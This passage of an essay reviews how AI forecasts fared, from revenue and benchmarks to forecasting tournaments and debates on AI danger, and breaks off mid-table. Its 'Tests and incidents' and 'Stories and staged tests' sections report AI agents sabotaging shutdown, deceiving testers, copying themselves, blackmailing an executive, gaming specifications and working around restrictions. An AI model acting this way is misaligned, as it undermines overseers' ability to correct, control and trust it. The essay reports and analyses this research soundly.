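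Forecasters who did not share his hostility also underestimated sales. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year in sales by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which critics had called wildly aggressive, underestimated the leading company's sales by more than 40%. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

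Skeptics may still be right to doubt that the companies can make a profit, despite their high revenue. In 2025 François Chollet suggested that the bubble would burst in 2026, which had not happened by early December. But according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit in the second. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its growth stopped, a forecast of financial trouble could come true even if its models got no worse.

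## Predictions about danger

The most serious forecast about AI is that machines far more capable than people will take over the world or kill everyone. Nobody can judge it yet, because nobody has built such machines. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on it in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. We can infer little about Yudkowsky's beliefs from these terms, since someone who saw no danger could treat the bet as a $100 loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

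Survival so far is weak evidence against the forecast of human extinction. Suppose one theory holds that AI becomes deadly only once it can outthink people at everything, and another holds that it never becomes deadly. Both predict that people are alive today, so their survival favours neither. If the first theory instead implied a 5% chance of disaster by now, someone who started by giving each theory a 50% probability would now give the first 48.7%. Any surviving record will also show the extinction forecast as failed or still open, because nobody would be left to record that it came true.

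By the same reasoning, years without a catastrophe don't count in favor of people who predict one. But they and their critics also made claims about how less capable machines would behave, how AI would progress and how people would misuse it, and many of these can be checked.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess to explain why.

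The argument is about any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system benefits from improving itself, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does later. It also benefits from consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. The system will protect its goal from change, since a book-lover who came to want to burn books would work against what they want now. It will resist being switched off, because a chess robot can't win games while it is off. And it will try to get more energy, matter and computing time, because these help with almost any goal.

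Suppose a chess-playing robot wins 100 games a day, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone switches it off for good. It would win about 10,000 games on average. Halving the risk doubles that number, which is more than the robot could gain by playing better chess. But this applies only if the robot's goal includes all future games. A robot whose only goal is to win its current game has no reason to survive beyond it, and most jobs that people give language models end within hours.

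Omohundro's claim has a weak version, that machines can start to protect themselves and gather resources even if nobody gave them that aim, and a strong version, that capable machines generally will. He made the strong claim, about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", but added that the drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted". A well-behaved machine is therefore not a counterexample if its makers trained it to behave well, or if it isn't powerful enough yet.

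The strong claim also has a theoretical weakness. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more choices open. But he put the odds that it would act to promote its own survival at no better than even. Real AI systems don't have random desires, though. Companies want them to finish long projects, which gives them more reason to keep running.

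### Tests and incidents

For years there was little evidence to test the argument against. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose, but no clear case of fully intentional power-seeking. Its explanation is that current systems are probably not sophisticated enough. That may be true, but it could explain any lack of evidence.

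*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and in some cases tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behaviour to systems pursuing a goal with tools and knowledge of their situation, not to a survival instinct. In a 2025 Palisade experiment, OpenAI's o3 learned while working through a set of problems that its computer would shut down. It interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

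There is also evidence that training can teach models to please whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues taught versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions were more inclined to do what the grader wanted. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model after safety tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

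Some incidents have happened outside simulations. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, and nothing suggests that Claude was seeking power. But the incidents are a mild example of what Omohundro predicted in 2008, that an intelligent machine would treat barriers as "problems to solve".

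The weak claim has therefore held, but the strong claim did worse in one study. If pursuing goals leads to power-seeking, more training that rewards success should produce more power-seeking. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this by giving the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of a small open model, saved at different stages of training. Another model judged whether each answer contained reasoning about, for example, how to evade shutdown or hide bad behaviour.

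The share of such answers was 25% after the model had learned from example answers and 38% after it had learned from people's preferences. It reached 46% early in the next stage, which rewarded correct solutions to problems in subjects like mathematics, then fell to 12% by the end. The peak is uncertain because two judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point, little better than chance. They agreed on 88% at the end, so the final figure is more reliable. This result counts against the idea that rewarding success always makes models seek power, but it covers only one family of models, and the test measured what they wrote, not what they did.

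### Stories and staged tests

Models may have learned the bad behaviour from stories and articles about dangerous AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training several versions of a model from scratch on different texts. They then described situations to each version and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was bad but would help it gain power or avoid shutdown.

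| Training text | Bad choices | Bad choices on topics the added stories did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most talk of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The training text clearly matters, and the good stories had a much larger effect than the bad ones. A model choosing at random would choose badly half the time, so the 45% rate of bad choices is not a sign of a strong urge for power. If models behave badly because of their training text, their behaviour can still do harm, but it doesn't confirm Omohundro's explanation, which requires only that a system have a goal.

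Another reading is that the tests themselves caused the bad behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls earlier findings "singular, often qualitative observations", and many testers did build situations in which bad behaviour was the obvious solution. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, models working for an imaginary company were shown its plan to replace them and an embarrassing secret about the executive in charge. Many of them resorted to blackmail.

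Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it thought it was a test. If the models were just playing the part that the testers seemed to want, the rate should have been higher when they suspected a test. The difference also makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

### What the doubters predicted

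Yann LeCun has long argued that machines will not seek power unless someone builds them to. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that AI has no survival instinct or urge to dominate because it never had to evolve by natural selection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off on the way, its best plan is to prevent that if it can, even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered that builders would include safeguards.

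Nobody built o3 to sabotage a shutdown, so LeCun's claim is wrong in substance as a forecast about self-protection. The claim could not be checked if training a model on people's stories or rewarding it for finished work counted as building in the drive to protect itself, because every machine would then count as built to do whatever it does. The part about domination has not failed, since no machine is known to have seriously tried to gain power over people. LeCun and Omohundro disagree about what happens when nobody builds in the drive or suppresses it, and in the tests so far, models have sometimes acted to protect themselves.

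Other doubters thought the subject was premature. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls a conference in 2015 at which he feared that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement from helping the poor. He assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. In 2026 he admits that he was wrong about AI's importance and that those institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought, but he does not endorse any one estimate of AI's danger. He now works for a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

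### The 2008 debate as a set of forecasts

Many early arguments for catastrophe assumed that AI would improve too quickly for anyone to react. During a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's argument in *AI Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008). The argument was that a machine could rewrite all its own code, which people can't do with their brains, and would get better at improving itself as it got smarter. One computer might therefore go from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM" and expected it to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected many inventors to build on each other's work, much as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

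In *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008), Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a constant outside force improves a system, its ability *y* grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the system's own ability drives the improvement, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially, as e^(*mt*). He thought such a process would either peter out or explode, and growth at a pace people could follow would require an unlikely coincidence. One reader pointed out that *m* can have any value. Ability doubles every year if *m* is 0.7 per year and every day if it is 0.7 per day, and the equation doesn't show which is more likely.

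| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Nearer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, with its hand-entered facts, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a working computer copy of a human brain? | AI | The copy, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will progress be sudden or gradual? | Sudden | Gradual | Hanson, but the main test is still to come |
| Will one project or many make the advances? | One small team | Many, sharing methods | Hanson |
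| What matters most? | A few deep insights | Knowledge, computing power and many small improvements | Hanson |

These verdicts largely agree with *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that gives Hanson a slight lead. The clearest difference is over computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous computers. His emphasis on better methods has held up well. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. But those improvements came from large organisations with a lot of computing power, not from what Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement".

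Hanson was also right that designs would converge and that improvements would spread. Most leading systems now use the same kind of network, and several companies are close to the lead. Some readers of the review objected that it is still hard to transfer what one language model has learned to another trained separately, and that companies usually train new models without reusing the old ones. This is a fair point in Yudkowsky's favour, but the spread of methods matters more to whether one project can get far ahead.

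The dispute over speed can't yet be settled. Yudkowsky expected the real jump only when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a leading textbook on the subject, so eighteen years of gradual progress, made nearly all by people, can't refute him. AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research noticeably, so his forecast is only now starting to be tested. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson asked for data showing that advances in AI come in bigger lumps than advances in other software. He put the chance of a sudden local jump above zero, but thought that possibility got too much attention.

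Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because such a simple network could do so many things. He remembered arguing in his debate with Hanson that people design cars without having a special part of the brain for it. The reviewer searched the text of the debate for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument, so Yudkowsky can't get full credit for the forecast. GPT-3 would probably still have surprised Hanson more, since he expected AI to need many specialised tools.

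### Garfinkel's criticism

In 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not trust his estimate more than those of others who had thought hard about the subject. Some of the examples can be scored:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to extinction by default. This was wrong.
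- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This was also wrong.

Garfinkel added Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, saying Yudkowsky had suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. That summary is too harsh because, according to Garfinkel's own footnote, Yudkowsky said this "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after years of slower growth.

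Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gave the main reply. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that people with clean records had often made no large claims, and that many researchers had moved towards Yudkowsky's views. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel answered that the first person to propose a theory isn't always the best judge of whether it is true.

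Ngo also argued that exact probabilities rarely change a decision. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that preventing other causes of extinction matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in most futures if the chance is below 50%.

Garfinkel added a comment to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after the discussion, conceding that the main conclusion needed more support. He had picked the examples because they were bad, as he said at the time. They are still good evidence that Yudkowsky used to expect dramatic events too soon, but weaker evidence about what a machine smarter than people would do, since neither early forecast tested that.

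### Warnings about misuse

Warnings about misuse have had more chances to come true, because people can do harm with much weaker systems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, saying that people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, as many people have since said, but later models made all three kinds of misuse common. OpenAI had said only that such misuse could happen, so its warning was at worst too early.

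Forecasts about persuasion have held up well. In October 2023 Sam Altman expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including AI-generated material, as the most severe global risk for the next two years, and warned that it could seriously disrupt elections. After that year's major elections, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. By one count that Nieman Lab reported, promoters of AI-generated advertisements spent $187 million in the American midterms of November 2026, over 3,000 times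 as much as in 2024. Nobody has shown that the advertisements changed a result.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) suggests why AI persuasion may have only a small effect on voters. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by about one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points, but voters have to be willing to have that conversation.

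Warnings about what AI could do in cyberattacks have proved right. In 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues warned that AI would make attacks cheaper by taking over skilled work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded.

Models have improved quickly since then. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models some extra access. The result therefore shows what an attacker might do with such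 a model, but not how much damage attackers will do to companies that defend themselves, often with AI.

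## How groups of forecasters did

Famous predictions are a poor guide to how well people forecast AI, because the wildest ones get the most attention. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks high-profile public predictions, had settled five and marked four of them as missed. All four overestimated how quickly AI would progress. When researchers have asked large groups fixed questions and later checked the outcomes, the groups have more often underestimated progress.

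### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group of superforecasters or experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

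By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. They covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. For four AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to a result at least that good.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
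|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, problems from school mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages should be compared with 50%, not 100%. Results should land above a good forecaster's median as often as below it, so the forecaster should give a result "at least this good" a chance of about 50% on average. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. But the questions weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. The evidence against both groups is therefore weaker than those odds suggest, though it is clearly stronger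 against the superforecasters.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the questions. This may be partly because superforecasters generally expected less change, which hurt their accuracy on AI but helped it on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

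Typical participants did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule.

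Discussion did not always improve the forecasts. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending had reached the low end of that range within months of the forecast. According to a reader's comment on a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to other participants.

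The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on human extinction to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy and estimates of any long-term risk. The tournament therefore doesn't support the claim that the best forecasters are either the most or the least worried. The accuracy score combined forecasts about AI benchmarks with forecasts about other topics, such as hydrogen prices, so foresight about AI may still be useful for judging its dangers.

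More questions resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Contests on benchmarks

In an earlier test in mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked superforecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best scores AI models would have on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in June 2022. Planned Obsolescence, written by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, reports how accurate the forecasts were.

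| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. This was somewhat understandable, because the benchmark's creators had written that bigger models were improving on it very slowly and that real progress would need new methods. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower, though he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did.

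Chance timing partly explains the size of the miss on MATH, but not the miss on MMLU. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50% on MATH, on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 13% would have looked too optimistic.

Steinhardt did much better the next time. In mid-2022 he gave ranges for July 2023. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was somewhat above it, at the 66th. He had learned from one bad year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could have seen that year's results too, but they still underestimated progress.

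Metaculus ran a broader contest, with prizes, on 111 questions about AI. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear outcomes, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the pooled forecasts on these were not too high or too low overall. But forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance.

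This could mean that AI was improving faster in tests than in its effects on the world, but Prieto doubts that the questions can show this. The questions about computing power were mostly about supercomputers that are used little for AI, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends partly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70% of them scored better than an even spread of probability over the possible answers, and their average score was well below the average for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Optimistic errors tended to be large. When the pooled forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall in the lowest 10% of the predicted distribution than in the next 40%. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have been only a quarter as likely.

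### Surveys of single milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay or assembling any Lego set. She asked other researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022. Alexander scored both surveys in 2023 with two other judges.

The 2016 group did well. Alexander counted six milestones that machines reached earlier than the median forecast and six that were late, though the dates in his table show at least seven late ones. The group's forecast of 2023 for the history essay was exactly right. Planned Obsolescence points out a pattern in the group's errors, with progress slower than expected in games and physical tasks and faster in language and programming.

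The 2022 group looks much worse. By 2023, nine milestones had come early, and the group had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. None had come late, but none could have, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024.

The other figure is better evidence. Forecasters gave each of the 32 milestones only a 10% chance of arriving before a particular date, so at most about three should have arrived that early, but eight did. About three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the median forecaster had expected to take four to ten years.

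The 2022 respondents predicted future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that it could have won the tournament. They predicted 2025 for classifying unfamiliar objects and for writing simple sorting programs, both of which machines had done in 2021.

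The respondents may have been applying a stricter standard for poker. Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, but players' stacks grow and shrink during a tournament. A stricter standard can't explain the forecasts about sorting programs. Alexander suggests that many people answer such questions with a length of time that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something of medium difficulty, whatever the year is. Between the surveys, every median would have moved six years later if everyone did this, and none would have moved if nobody did and there had been no news. The typical median moved three years later.

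People who answer like this will be accurate only by luck. The order of their predicted dates also suggests this, since Alexander found a correlation of just 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 group expected a milestone and how soon it came.

Researchers were furthest off on mathematics. In 2016, their median date for machines proving theorems good enough for the top journals was 2066. It fell to 2037 in the 2022 survey, then rose to about 2045 in the 2023 survey, which according to AI Impacts had 2,778 participants and mostly the same questions. Machines proved such theorems in 2026. The 2022 survey, made before ChatGPT, was the closest, but its date was eleven years too late.

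### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 participants after the year ended. The survey is a fairer test than most because forecasts on every question could turn out too high or too low. Participants could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result.

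| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
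| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, 81% of participants' ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share expected of well-calibrated forecasts. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66% to 73% after publication, so the true share may be slightly different. On revenue and public concern, only 65% of the ranges contained the result. Participants had years of benchmark scores to extrapolate from, but much less data on these two questions.

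The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, but it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 gave a median about 30 points too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 exceeded their forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. People who answered after the announcement were about 10 points too high.

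Forecasters who predicted too low a score on Cybench had two main reasons. Some thought the test was hard and ignored how fast scores were already rising. Others expected companies to keep quiet about a model that was good at hacking. For SWE-bench Verified, forecasters pointed out that companies trained their models with that test in mind and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. Epoch AI's reviewer finds these arguments sound and can't say why scores stopped at 81%.

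Survey participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. On weapons, many participants had reasoned that a model could not invent a truly new one. They had overlooked that a model could also reach the higher level by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

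These participants were not typical. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance.

Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, the reverse of what people usually say about enthusiasts.

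### The LEAP panel and time horizons

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It compares the forecasts of leading AI researchers, economists and company staff with those of superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking among the most accurate 2% in at least one year of a tournament run for American intelligence agencies. That tournament was about world politics, where predictions of little change are usually right.

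One early result shows that the panel's forecasts can go out of date quickly and may rest on little data. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each and GPT-5.2 solved five, so it reached the score forecast for 2030 by solving four more problems.

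The panel also forecasts time horizons. METR, which devised the measure, times human experts on software tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the record at 80% reliability was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (the Forecasting Research Institute mentions this in its summary).

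Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the pace in 2025 at a doubling every three and a half months, measured at 50% reliability. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach almost eight hours by the end of 2026, so the panel forecast as if the recent acceleration would not last.

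Cotra, who now works at METR, knowingly made a similar mistake. In January 2026, the longest time horizon at 50% reliability was just under five hours. Extending the older trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 hours in case the faster trend continued. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she changed her guess to more than 100 hours.

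She also explains why such figures are becoming hard to interpret. METR had only 19 tasks that took people longer than eight hours, so its 12-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Projects that take several months also often consist of smaller jobs, so a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Its time horizon would then jump without a comparable jump in ability.

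Careless wording can spoil the results of even a well-run panel. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, but someone could be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and still be sure that progress will not be rapid. Readers objected, and the institute corrected its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

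Panel members have been raising their forecasts. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, they rated on a ten-point scale how important AI will be by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Does everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and researchers were closer. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, usually slightly. Todd's own formal forecasts also tended to be too low, with three results falling within his ranges and two far exceeding them.

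This conclusion is biased because most of Todd's questions were about the end of 2026 or later. A forecast of a record score can be proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until its deadline passes. So in October, the questions on which progress had been fast already had answers, and any on which it had been slow were still open. Alexander's score for the 2022 survey has the same flaw. The review of 2025 does not, and it found that results beat the median forecast on five of seven questions, two of them only barely.

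The direction of error has also depended on what people were forecasting.

| Forecasts | Faster than expected | Slower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, researchers | Language, programming | Games, physical tasks |
| Metaculus contest, to 2023 | Benchmark scores | Supercomputers, number of papers |
| 2021, Hypermind | MATH, MMLU | |
| 2022, tournament | Four AI results | Climate technology |
| End of 2024, AI Digest survey | Hacking, computer use, revenue | Fixing software bugs, public concern |
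| 2025–26, LEAP | Programming, mathematics, time horizons | Mostly still open |

In nearly every study since 2021, outside forecasters have underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests. More recently, they have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. This pattern doesn't hold for most other subjects, or for the people who expected the most progress. Progress in 2025 ran at only about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, although AI Futures Project gets 75–84% when it averages individual predictions instead of categories.

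The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, is another counterexample. It has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most said that a specific event would happen within twelve months, so a miss usually means that the prediction was too early. In 2023, for instance, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and in 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China, which did not happen until 2022. A few misses were too pessimistic, such as the prediction that investors would lose interest in humanoid robots.

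The forecasters grade their own predictions. Of their ten predictions from 2025, only two were full hits, but five partial hits at half credit raised the score from 20% to 45%. In an analysis of their earlier predictions, they scored 75% on what companies would do and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Each of the last two categories had only four predictions, so a full hit in place of one miss would have raised its score to 63%.

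Forecasters missed badly in 2021 and 2022 and were close in 2023 and 2025, but progress has outpaced their forecasts again in 2026. They did worst when progress sped up, because most either extended the older, slower trend or expected a return to it.

### Machines as forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Silver said ten to fifteen years and Cowen one to two.

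Cowen was much closer. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

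Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points a question. By summer 2026, their lead had fallen to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. Adding more systems to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points.

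## Which ways of reasoning did better, and what follows today

Skeptics and enthusiasts have often made opposite mistakes with the same kind of argument. Early vision researchers expected quick results partly because seeing takes people no effort. Hofstadter expected that a program would need general intelligence to become a chess champion, because great chess takes people a lot of thought. Both judged what is hard for a machine by what is hard for a person, so it makes more sense to compare arguments than people or camps.

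### Six kinds of argument

| Argument | Best success | Worst failure | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
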